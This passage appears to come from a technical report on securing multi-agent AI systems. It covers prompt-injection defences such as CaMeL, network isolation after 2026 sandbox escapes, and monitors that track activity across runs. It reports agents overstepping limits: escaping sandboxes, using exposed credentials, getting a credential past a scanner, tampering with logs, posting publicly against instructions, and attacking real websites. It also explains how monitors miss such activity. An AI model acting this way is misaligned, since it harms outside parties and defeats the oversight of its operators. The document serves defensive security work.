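- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An email assistant with all three could leak the whole inbox after reading one hostile message. A developer could prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by keeping it away from the real inbox, or by having a person confirm each outgoing message. The last option brings back approval fatigue, and Meta warns that a user may confirm blindly. Meta supports the rule with worked examples but gives no figures for attacks prevented or tasks lost.

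A group of agents can easily have all three properties even when each agent satisfies the rule. For example, one agent might read web pages, a second might read private files and a third might send email. A developer should therefore count the combined properties of all the agents that can influence one another. Meta also suggests that an agent may browse the web first and then give up outside communication before it opens private data. In a group, every agent that it can still write to would have to give up outside communication too.

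Some useful groups will need all three properties, and a narrow channel can then limit the damage. *L3M* (2026) gives the example of a private agent that can read a project's source code but has no network access, and a researcher agent that can search for papers but cannot read the code. They communicate only by mail. The private agent asks for recent work on some method, and the researcher replies with a summary. Hostile text in a paper might persuade the private agent to put source code in its questions, but the researcher can only leak what those questions contain. If all the questions together always fill exactly *k* bytes, at most 8*k* bits of the code can escape, however much the researcher sends out. (The length has to be fixed because a varying length would itself carry information.)

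With 200 bytes, the bound is 1,600 bits. That is far too little for a large program but enough for six 256-bit keys, so the private agent should not be able to read keys. The bound assumes that the two agents have no other channel, and L3M does not yet enforce the size limit.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps hostile text from changing the plan of an agent that reads it. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. A planning model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the applicants' data. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has a second model with no tools summarise them, and sends the summary to Julie. An instruction hidden in an applicant's record might spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program.

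*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the software that runs the program also labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before each tool call. These checks go further than a sandbox, which can allow or block email but cannot check whether a particular email contains something its recipient should not see. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with comparable task performance.

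This protection does not automatically extend to groups of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave the applicant task to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. A database record contained a hostile instruction, which had no effect on the first two agents because they handled the record as data. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the entire message as a request from its user. The notification agent sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to an outside address.

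Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes only that users can request fairly ordinary sequences of steps, such as fetching something and passing it on. It does not imply that most requests are dangerous.

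Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The receiving planner gets the instruction but not the values, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

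| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent produced most of the improvement. In every attack that still succeeded, data became an instruction as it passed to another agent.

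On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator directs four specialists, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. When a planner cannot see a result before choosing the next step, its plan has to cover every possible format and complication in advance. The drops were smaller for stronger models. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points with CaMeL in each agent and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL.

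Those two models had also resisted nearly all the attacks without CaMeL. A developer who uses CaMeL with them would give up about 14 points of task success to prevent attacks that rarely worked in this test. That may not be worthwhile for routine work. It makes more sense when a single leak would do serious harm, because real attackers, unlike the benchmark's fixed attacks, can adapt to a particular model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general robustness.

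The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on what data each tool may receive, so these tests measured only whether hostile text could change the plan. Hostile text that leaves the plan unchanged can still put false information into a summary or influence which of several planned steps the program takes.

CaMeL also depends on its planning model to produce safe plans. If that model plans on its own to break into someone else's server, as the July agents did, the software will run the plan unless a policy forbids one of the calls. Whatever the plan, *SafeFlow* holds back irreversible actions, such as sending data outside or deleting files, until it has traced the information behind them across all the agents. It blocks any action that would send private data to an outside recipient and any deletion the task does not require.

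Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. Task completion fell far less than it did with CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, but far more attacks succeeded, though the benchmarks differ. When the researchers disguised the harmful requests with known jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards), between 19.1% and 32.3% succeeded. The disguises probably misled the language models that SafeFlow relies on.

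## Limiting network access

An approved tool call can start a program that tries to open its own connections, and the network's rules determine which of them succeed. These rules form the network boundary, which separates the systems an agent can reach from those it can't.

A network boundary is easy to draw in the wrong place because it has to account for every system an agent can reach, directly or through other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated" because agents could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service. That description was accurate for the sandboxes' own connections, but it left out the service's internet connection, which agents used to reach Hugging Face.

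### Finding transitive paths

A small reachability graph makes such paths visible. Draw an arrow from one system to another if the first can open a connection to the second. With two sandboxes, a simplified version of OpenAI's July environment looks like this:

sandbox A → package service → internet

sandbox B → package service → internet

A reviewer can find everything that sandbox A can reach by listing A, adding each system that an arrow leads to from a system already on the list, and repeating until nothing new appears. The first pass adds the package service and the second adds the internet, which a review of only A's own connections would miss.

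No arrow leads into sandbox B, so B never appears on A's list. Agents in A and B could still leave notes for each other in the package service. The graph shows only who can open a connection, so a developer also needs the diagram of information flow from the previous section.

A path in the graph is not always usable. The package service was supposed to fetch packages, not to forward whatever an agent sent it, so an agent could get through only by misusing it. One way to measure a boundary is to count the controls that would have to fail along each path. If *c* is that count, the boundary is only as strong as its weakest path:

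*d* = min *c*(path).

In July *d* was 1, because a failure of the package service alone was enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the standard that compromising one workload (a job running on the research machines) or one supporting service should not by itself open the internet or other internal networks, which amounts to *d* ≥ 2.

Agents can't reach the internet through the package service if either the sandboxes' connection to the service or the service's connection to the internet is removed. If the service loses its internet connection, a separate program can download packages from a fixed list and copy them in, as long as it accepts no requests from the sandboxes. Agents then can't install anything that the developer left off the list. OpenAI removed the sandboxes' connection to the service by taking Artifactory out of this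 research environment.

### Layers of isolation

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a redesigned research network with several layers. The innermost layer is the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. OpenAI's earlier sandboxes were containers, which are lighter but share the core of an operating system with other programs on the same machine. On July 9, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine underneath their containers. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes built on virtual machines. These are stronger, but OpenAI's own models broke out of some of them in later tests, according to Constantin in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026).

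The next layer is default denial of egress, which refuses every outgoing connection that no rule permits. Another layer had already failed when one of the two July 9 agents tried to reach the internet from the virtual machine. The outbound controls refused the connection, but the agent then got out through the package service.

OpenAI had already described default denial as policy for its research infrastructure in 2024, together with a list of approved destinations. The July failure was in an exception to that policy.

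Each approved destination is such an exception, so the list of destinations needs as much care as the rule. An entry is safest when it names one machine and one kind of request. A large website where anyone can post is a poor entry, because permission to download from it may also allow uploads. This happened at OpenAI before the July incident. Some training tasks gave agents web content through a centrally controlled service meant for fetching information. On May 26, agents used this service, along with credentials that other people had exposed, to create a repository on Hugging Face's live website.

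OpenAI now enforces network limits both in the sandbox and in the cluster, the group of machines that runs the sandboxes. If an agent takes control of its sandbox and deletes the rules there, its next connection attempt still has to pass the cluster's gateways and firewalls, which apply their own rules.

Both sets of rules are useless if the agent can rewrite them. By July 19, agents had taken credentials for OpenAI's cloud network and used them to create new entry points, which could have exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet. OpenAI now uses technical controls to stop workloads, and any services they compromise, from changing their own boundaries or opening new outbound paths. This probably means that network rules must be changeable only from accounts that no workload can use.

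OpenAI says the rebuilding caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On July 20 it initially blocked all outbound access from the affected research sandboxes. It also paused its frontier models (its most capable ones) in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. A month later, many were still waiting to move to the new environments.

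### Why layers must fail independently

Suppose that each of two layers fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one case in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a cause that strikes both layers. These shared failures alone occur in

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005,

or one case in 20,000. The remaining failures can still coincide by chance, but that adds less than one case in a million. An overlap of only 5% therefore makes a joint failure about 50 times as likely. Over 20,000 runs, a developer should expect about one joint failure instead of 0.02.

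Improving each layer helps less than one might hope. If both failed only once in 10,000 cases, chance coincidences would become 100 times rarer, but shared failures would become only 10 times rarer. A third layer with the same weakness would not reduce the shared failures at all. More generally, if each layer fails with probability *p* and a share β of its failures strikes both, shared failures outnumber coincidences roughly when

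β*p* > *p*², or β > *p*.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, an overlap of just over 0.1% is enough. Above that, a developer usually gains more from finding what the layers share than from adding another layer.

These figures are based on random failures, which understates the risk. Agents may search for weaknesses, and an agent that finds one can tell others, as happened on the July message board. The calculation is better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real network will fail.

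In July, the sandbox and the outbound controls both made an exception for Artifactory, so its failure defeated both. Layers can also share a credential, a configuration file, software with an undiscovered flaw, or an administrator who can change every layer. A developer can list each layer's dependencies and look for anything that appears twice. Using different software for each layer removes one common cause of failure but gives staff more to configure, and OpenAI warns that agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

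### OpenAI's offline copy of the web

Under the August design, OpenAI barred high-risk workloads from any direct or transitive internet access and gave them only a service that holds cached copies of web content. Other research workloads could use that service to fetch live pages, but only case by case. OpenAI tightened its restrictions after a model in training reached the internet on September 20. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, describes an "offline world" for its most capable models.

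Those models still need to practise finding information, operating websites and using software tools, because their later work involves these tasks. OpenAI therefore indexed and stored a large number of web pages in advance, and the models search and browse only those pages.

A stored copy of web pages is safer than a service that fetches live ones because nothing the agent sends reaches an outside website. If the agent submits a police department's online form, for example, the department doesn't receive it. The agent also can't use a password exposed on a stored page, because it can't reach the site where the password works.

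But the store is still a shared service, so one agent's searches must not affect what another agent finds. A search index that ranked pages by how often agents opened them would let agents send signals by opening certain pages repeatedly.

The isolation is also incomplete because, according to Constantin, OpenAI still needs some outside links to run and monitor the tests. These links are arrows in the reachability graph, so OpenAI has to protect them as carefully as it should have protected Artifactory.

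### Anthropic's suspension of live access

Anthropic had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier, on October 9. It did so after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
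- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using outside services to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

The last group involves a small transitive path, since the agent used another service to reach content that its tool would not fetch directly. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the cases it had found had minimal impact, and it considered them much less severe than its earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests.

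The two companies made similar decisions in response to different problems. OpenAI's model had reached the internet even though OpenAI meant to prevent it. In most of Anthropic's cases, Claude seems to have had web access for a legitimate purpose and then misused it. Stronger isolation could have stopped the OpenAI model, but it would not have prevented the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the police website was inside the network boundary Anthropic had set.

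OpenAI's decision applies to the training of its most capable models, while Anthropic's applies to evaluations. Anthropic also disclosed actions during internal use, which its suspension does not cover.

OpenAI says it will keep its rule until better safeguards are in place, citing the state of alignment and monitoring and the security of the internet's infrastructure. The infrastructure reason is strong because a developer can't repair the websites an agent might attack, however often it tests its own sandbox, and the owners of those websites never agreed to take part in its experiments.

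### Intended and accidental connections

In the summer of 2026, agents in two sets of evaluations had live internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, connected its agents on purpose. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, meant to keep its agents offline but misconfigured the environment. OpenAI (2026) described both cases in August.

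UK AISI told its agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. It gave them live internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. In 10 runs, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 unsanctioned actions online. UK AISI considers this gap in the instructions a possible cause.

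GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19. In one, it used a credential that another company's agent had left publicly accessible and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI found no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server.

The exposed credential is a warning for anyone who runs several agents, because the internet is itself a shared service that can connect agents even when their developers have not.

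Irregular's agents had instructions to find hidden information in a simulated environment. The instructions said the agents had no internet access, but the environment was online by mistake, and the name of one fictional target happened to match a real domain. An OpenAI model could therefore reach the real website without a sophisticated escape. It broke into the site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, and then used credentials it found there.

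Anthropic had four incidents in tests built by one evaluation partner, again with models that believed they were offline. Android Authority identifies Irregular as the partner in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed credentials and a production database with several hundred rows. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The package stayed online for about an hour, ran on 15 systems and exposed a security company's credentials.

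At UK AISI, the agents were authorized to act only on the simulated networks, but the network boundary let them reach much more. Only their instructions restricted them further, and those were incomplete. At Irregular, the actual network boundary did not match the agents' authority, although the intended one did. The false statement about the network probably made the problem worse, because an agent that believes it is offline has little reason to question whether a website is real.

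An accidental connection can also go unnoticed for longer than one that staff know about. UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January that the company found only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts that might have involved internet access but missed a set that also had access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. One likely reason for the difference is that people tend to watch a connection they know about. These are only a few incidents, though, and the organisations used different monitoring.

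UK AISI stopped the related evaluations and isolated the affected machines. Irregular paused its tests, notified the affected third parties and added safeguards to the environment. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions.

A tester in UK AISI's position could put the tools in an offline store beforehand, or limit the connection to approved download sites and state what else is forbidden. A tester in Irregular's position could have each sandbox try to contact a known outside address before the test begins, and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. A separate network block in the cluster would also guard against a mistake in the sandbox's settings. Fictional targets can use domain endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no public website can use them.

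Misconfiguration deserves at least as much attention as sandbox escapes. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations run in its own sandboxes and found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system.

### What agents lose offline

An offline store has no information about this morning's prices, a court ruling from last week or the newest version of a software library. It also leaves out much of what makes the web difficult, such as sites that change between visits, require a login, reject a form or fail halfway through an order. A stored page shows only how the site looked before someone clicked, so a developer who wants agents to learn what happens after a click has to build a working imitation of the site.

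The loss of realism affects safety measurements too. UK AISI wanted to know what a capable attacker could do, and attackers have internet access. A test without it might underestimate a model's ability and lead the developer to choose safeguards that are too weak. An agent may also notice that no page is newer than a certain date, conclude that it is being tested and behave differently.

Some tasks become impossible offline, and OpenAI's agents showed in May and July that an agent blocked from completing a task can start looking for a way around the restrictions. Developers who cut live access therefore need to find the tasks that depend on it and either store the material each task needs or remove the task. They should also let agents report that a task can't be done.

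Live access does not remove the pressure. On May 13, an agent with web access needed the same protein file that had prompted the first note on Artifactory a day earlier. Ordinary searches failed, so the agent used someone's exposed credential to look for the file on Hugging Face. Web access increased both the agent's options for searching and the harm it could do.

### The case for limited live access

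The argument for keeping some live access is that many agents will eventually work online. If a model has never used the live web in training or testing, its first mistakes there may happen while it works for customers. A developer would learn more by first allowing access to a few low-risk sites and monitoring the model closely.

That argument is weaker for the most capable hacking models. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports cybersecurity experts saying that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for these models, and that tests may need a fully closed environment. This seems right when the task is to attack something and the usual safeguards are off. It is less convincing for a test of whether an agent can compare train times, where the agent has less reason to break anything and the developer can leave the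 agent's safeguards on.

A developer can refresh a store of downloaded web pages every day as a compromise between a fixed store and an open connection. The program that downloads the pages follows a schedule and takes no requests from agents, so agents cannot affect what leaves the network. Their information is at most a day old, which is recent enough for many tasks but not for booking a flight.

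A riskier option is a service that fetches live pages from an approved list. Each request then reveals which page the agent chose. With 1,000 pages on the list, that is at most

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits,

apart from anything the agent conveys through the timing of its requests. If the agent could write any address it liked, one request could carry a whole secret key, as a free-text message can. The service should also hold no credentials and refuse to submit forms. An agent that has to send something, such as a booking, could pass the request to a person or to a separate tool that accepts only that kind of transaction.

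## Detecting activity that builds up across runs

Limits on single requests or single runs do not limit the total across runs. If a developer sets an alert for any run that uploads more than 5 MB, 1,000 runs can each upload 2 MB to the same outside address, for a total of 2 GB, without triggering it. Lowering the threshold to 1 MB would catch them, but it would also flag every harmless run that uploads a 2 MB report. The developer needs a monitor that adds up the uploads to each address across runs.

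### The units a monitor can judge

The amount of activity a monitor examines at once affects what it can find. Five units of activity are useful to examine, and each can reveal something the others miss.

| Unit | What it contains | A case that shows up only there |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One tool call | Among thousands of commands, one deletes a folder, and a summary of the run leaves it out |
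| Trajectory | One agent's steps within a run | An agent gets a credential past a scanner in several steps that each look acceptable |
| Run | The trajectories of all the agents on a team | One subagent reads a customer list, and another emails out "meeting notes" that contain it |
| All runs of one task | Every attempt at that task | After months without a correct answer, thirty runs produce the same correct answer in one afternoon |
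| All runs that share an account, credential or resource | Runs that may have different tasks and users | 1,000 runs each upload 2 MB to one address |

When an agent works alone, its trajectory covers the whole run. Thirty correct answers to the same question could mean that the answer has leaked or that agents have found a way to cheat, but a better model could also explain them.

The July 2026 message board was visible mainly through activity on a shared resource, Artifactory. All the agents on the board used it, but they had many different tasks, so comparing runs of the same task would not have linked them. The alert that finally exposed the attack, on July 19, concerned credentials. According to OpenAI, it flagged unusual requests to identity management systems.

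A run can belong to several groups at once, since it has an account, may use several credentials and may contact dozens of addresses. The developer therefore needs a separate total for each account, credential and address. With only account totals, the developer would miss the 2 GB leak if each of the 1,000 runs came from a different account.

### What makes runs linkable

The harness can give every run a permanent identifier and attach it to each log entry, along with the user's account and the task. Names that agents choose for themselves are not reliable enough, since an agent can use another's name, as one of the July agents did when posting. Delegation records show which agent launched which, so a monitor can trace twenty subagents back to one request.

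Logs of credential use can link runs that never exchanged a message. When many runs share one credential, its log links them but may not show which run did what. Giving each run its own credential under a common account solves this. Logs of shared resources are the last resort for runs that have no account, task or credential in common. If one run writes a file and another opens it a week later, the storage log may be the only record that connects them.

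These records are useful only if someone can search them together. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that separate monitoring systems can each show normal operations while the agents behave abnormally as a group. In its example, general support agents resolve 84% of cases themselves, while account management agents resolve 69% and send 7% to general support. Each figure is normal for that team, but if general support were sending some of those cases back, customers could be passed repeatedly between the two teams without either team's monitor showing it.

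The records also have to be out of the agents' reach, since the July agents tried to tamper with logs, as Greenblatt reports.

### What lasts from one run to the next

An agent usually starts each session with a fresh context, so anything that builds up across sessions has to be stored elsewhere. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) lists places where this can happen. They include an agent's memory, a search index and a shared notepad, as well as places that are easier to overlook, such as a database row, a scheduled job or a setting that the next agent reads. Build-up can also happen in the mind of a human reviewer who sees related requests over many days, or on the computer of a user who combines the answers.

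The record of where information came from is often lost as the information passes through these places. In one of Azarafrooz's examples, a secret from a settings file ends up as ordinary prose in a weekly digest, and a later session sends it out in a status update. Nothing in the digest shows that the secret came from a protected file. Whenever an agent writes to lasting storage, the harness could record the source run and any confidentiality label, and it could refuse writes to places that can't hold such a record.

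Agents should carry over as little information between runs as their work allows, but a monitor needs some record of past runs, or it will evaluate each run in isolation. That record might be a running total, a list of suspicious excerpts or complete transcripts.

### The privacy cost of linking customers' activity

Linking runs creates a profile of the person behind them. If a customer asks about a medical condition in one conversation and a dispute with an employer in another, a monitor that links the two holds more information about the customer than either conversation contains. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users' interactions. The privacy risk grows if companies share monitoring signals with one another.

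How much data a monitor must keep across runs depends on what it is used for. Enforcing an upload limit takes only one number for each account or address, but finding a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests requires keeping some of the text of those requests.

A developer can also look for abnormal activity before checking which accounts were involved. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes a two-stage method. The first stage scores a period by comparing its overall distribution of actions with what is normal for that item, region or stream of content, without seeing who took part. After that score is fixed, the second stage searches the participation logs for accounts that keep appearing in abnormal periods. An abnormal distribution does not prove coordination, and an account is not suspicious just because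 it appears often.

This would work for the 2 GB leak, because the total sent to one address is abnormal no matter who sent it. It would work less well for a small harmful project hidden in millions of ordinary conversations, because the project would barely change the overall distribution. For those cases, the developer can at least restrict who may read linked records and delete them after a fixed period. A shorter period protects customers better but lets a patient attacker wait until the records of earlier steps are deleted.

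### Cumulative budgets

A cumulative budget caps a total across many runs. For example, a developer might allow all runs together to upload 50 MB a day to addresses that are not on an approved list. The 1,000 runs in the opening example would use up this budget after 25 uploads, and the harness would block the rest, so 50 MB would leak that day instead of 2 GB. Budgets can also limit spending, file deletions, new accounts or failed logins.

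If 1,000 parallel runs check the budget at the same moment, each may find it unused and go ahead. The harness therefore has to reserve part of the budget for each upload before it starts. Daily resets leave another gap, since runs could upload 50 MB just before midnight and 50 MB just after. A rolling limit on the previous 24 hours closes that gap.

Budgets can also interrupt legitimate work, because one faulty agent can use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for the others. Giving each team a smaller budget within the overall one would limit the disruption to that agent's team. A budget doesn't detect activity that stays below the cap, so runs that upload 49 MB every day would send out almost 18 GB in a year.

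### Detecting a small, lasting change with CUSUM

Sequential detection looks for such patterns by updating its evidence after each new reading. A well-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and which factories use for quality control. After each reading, it calculates

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Here *x*(*t*) is the latest reading, *S*(*t* − 1) is the score so far and *k* is an allowance that the method subtracts each time. The score starts at zero.

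Suppose runs on an account normally upload 1 MB each, and the amount rises to 1.5 MB. With *k* = 1.25, every run at the higher level adds 0.25 to the score. If *h* = 5 and there is no noise, the score reaches the limit after

5 / (1.5 − 1.25) = 20 runs,

and the next run raises the alarm. A limit of 5 MB on single runs would never notice the change.

The zero in the formula keeps the score from going negative, so normal runs can't offset larger uploads later. Without it, 100 normal runs would lower the score by 0.25 each, to −25. The account could then upload 1.5 MB in each of the next 100 runs before the score returned to zero.

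Real readings vary, so the developer has to choose how high to set the threshold *h*. Three harmless runs in a row that upload 3 MB each add 3 × 1.75 = 5.25 to the score, which sets off a false alarm at *h* = 5 but not at *h* = 10. However, if each run uploads an extra 0.5 MB, the higher threshold delays detection from 20 runs to 40, by which time 20 MB more than normal has left instead of 10 MB.

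The allowance *k* determines which changes the method detects fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance for detecting a given shift is halfway between the normal level and the shifted one, as 1.25 is here. No other allowance detects that shift sooner on average for the same rate of false alarms. A smaller allowance is better for detecting smaller shifts but makes the method slower to detect large ones.

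Statisticians usually measure the trade-off by the average run length, which the statistical software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. "Run" here means a series of readings, not an agent's attempt at a task. The average run length should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift. In an example from SigmaXL, another software company, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is about 4.77, both in standard deviations. False alarms then come every 370 readings on average, but half of them come within 255.

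SigmaXL's example watches for both increases and decreases. Watching only for increases roughly doubles the interval, to about 740 readings. That may sound like a long time, but a developer with a million accounts and one reading a day from each would still get

1,000,000 / 740 ≈ 1,350 false alarms a day.

These figures assume that readings follow a normal distribution. Agents' uploads probably don't, since a few runs move far more data than the rest, so a developer should set *h* by testing it on real records.

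CUSUM also misses an account that always uploads 1.2 MB per run, because that amount stays below the allowance and the score never rises. It could miss a slow increase too if the developer keeps recalculating the normal level from recent data, because each increase becomes part of the new normal. A fixed budget catches both once the total is large enough, which is a good reason to use budgets and CUSUM together.

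### Monitoring one long run

Totals work for quantities such as megabytes, but a monitor has to interpret text to recognise that an agent is working around a restriction. OpenAI built such a monitor for the model it had trained for very long tasks, after failures led the company to pause internal access to the model.

In one of these failures, the model had found a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. It was instructed to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public proposal on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up, but this one got past the block after about an hour of trying and posted its method. OpenAI soon closed the proposal, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

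In the other failure, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a scanner blocked a credential, the model got it through over several steps, and openly described this as a way around the scanner in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. A monitor that read the whole record would have had a good chance of noticing, at least while the model wrote down its intentions.

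The new monitor reviews the trajectory as it develops and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user therefore makes the final decision, but wants the task finished and may approve too readily, as users of coding agents often do.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. In one, the model started a second agent with approvals switched off when it had no need to. In another, it explored its user's other machines and tried and failed to enter some belonging to other employees. In a third, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to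 stop, but the command timed out.

The last two ratings seem generous. Both attempts could have done more harm if they had succeeded, so the outcome may have influenced the rating more than the behaviour did. The replays are also imperfect because the model did not always repeat the original action. OpenAI published no detection rate, false-alarm rate or cost. It said the first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only limited internal use.

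Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of simulated conversations. In some, a user divides a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of these divided tasks while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged the agent's latest action using the whole conversation caught 94%.

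Most earlier tests credit a monitor for a flag at any point, but Pramod and colleagues also checked when the flag came. They defined a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so a flag between those messages counts as well timed. Among monitors that judged the agent's actions, the first flag fell inside the window in only 33% to 50% of the divided tasks. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered the share by about 12 percentage points on average for monitors running on one of the models. Monitors that judged actions using that same model did much better on prompt injection, where the first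 flag fell inside the window in 62% to 95% of harmful transcripts.

Nearly all the badly timed flags on divided tasks came too early. Flagging too early is less serious than flagging too late because it can still prevent harm. But if the agent has taken only preparatory steps, a reviewer has little evidence to justify stopping the user. Most of the monitoring models also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step, even though no harm was going to happen.

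For a developer who wants one monitor for several threats, it seems better to judge the agent's actions than people's requests. A monitor that judged requests was slightly better than one that judged actions at detecting divided tasks, but it was little better than chance at detecting prompt injection, where the user's requests are innocent.

### Finding projects divided across conversations

OpenAI's replays and Pramod and colleagues' transcripts each cover one session or conversation, however long, so they don't show whether a monitor can connect separate runs. This problem arose in practice in 2025, when Anthropic discovered a spying campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

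Giving a monitor more history is not enough to detect activity that builds up across runs. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only saw more of the history missed it, and the only one that caught it tracked growing suspicion. Three other studies tested ways to choose what a monitor remembers.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used a monitor that kept the requests a first classifier had rated most suspicious, up to 30 per account. A language model read these alongside each new request and decided whether the user was harmful. A simpler monitor kept only the latest requests, so it lost the harmful ones when enough harmless ones followed.

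Azarafrooz used the same model for three monitors. The first kept 50 messages from all of an agent's sessions, again choosing those that seemed most informative. The second read each session separately, and the third read the full log in order.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can link related requests even when they come from different accounts. The system gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with others that have similar content. When the sum of the highest scores in a group passes a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone.

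| Study | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2025) | AUC of 0.86, against 0.71 for single requests | Rise when harmless requests dilute harmful ones | One extra model call per request |
| Azarafrooz | 19 of 26 attacks, against 14 for separate sessions and 13 for the full log | 3 of 14 difficult harmless cases, against 9 and 7 | More than half of the memory reprocessed at each check, on average |
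| Brown and colleagues (2026), 10 times as much harmless traffic | 81–87% of campaigns, against 75% for an ordinary monitor | 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations, against 2.7% | Little added delay for about 99% of requests |
| Brown and colleagues (2026), 100 times as much | 65.8%, against 55% | 1.47% for both | Little added delay for about 99% of requests |

(AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

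The 2025 study does span conversations, but it built each test user from 10 to 400 past requests drawn at random. It therefore seems to measure how well a monitor spots accounts with many suspicious requests more than how well it reconstructs a single project. Its method also depends on users keeping the same account, because a new account has no history.

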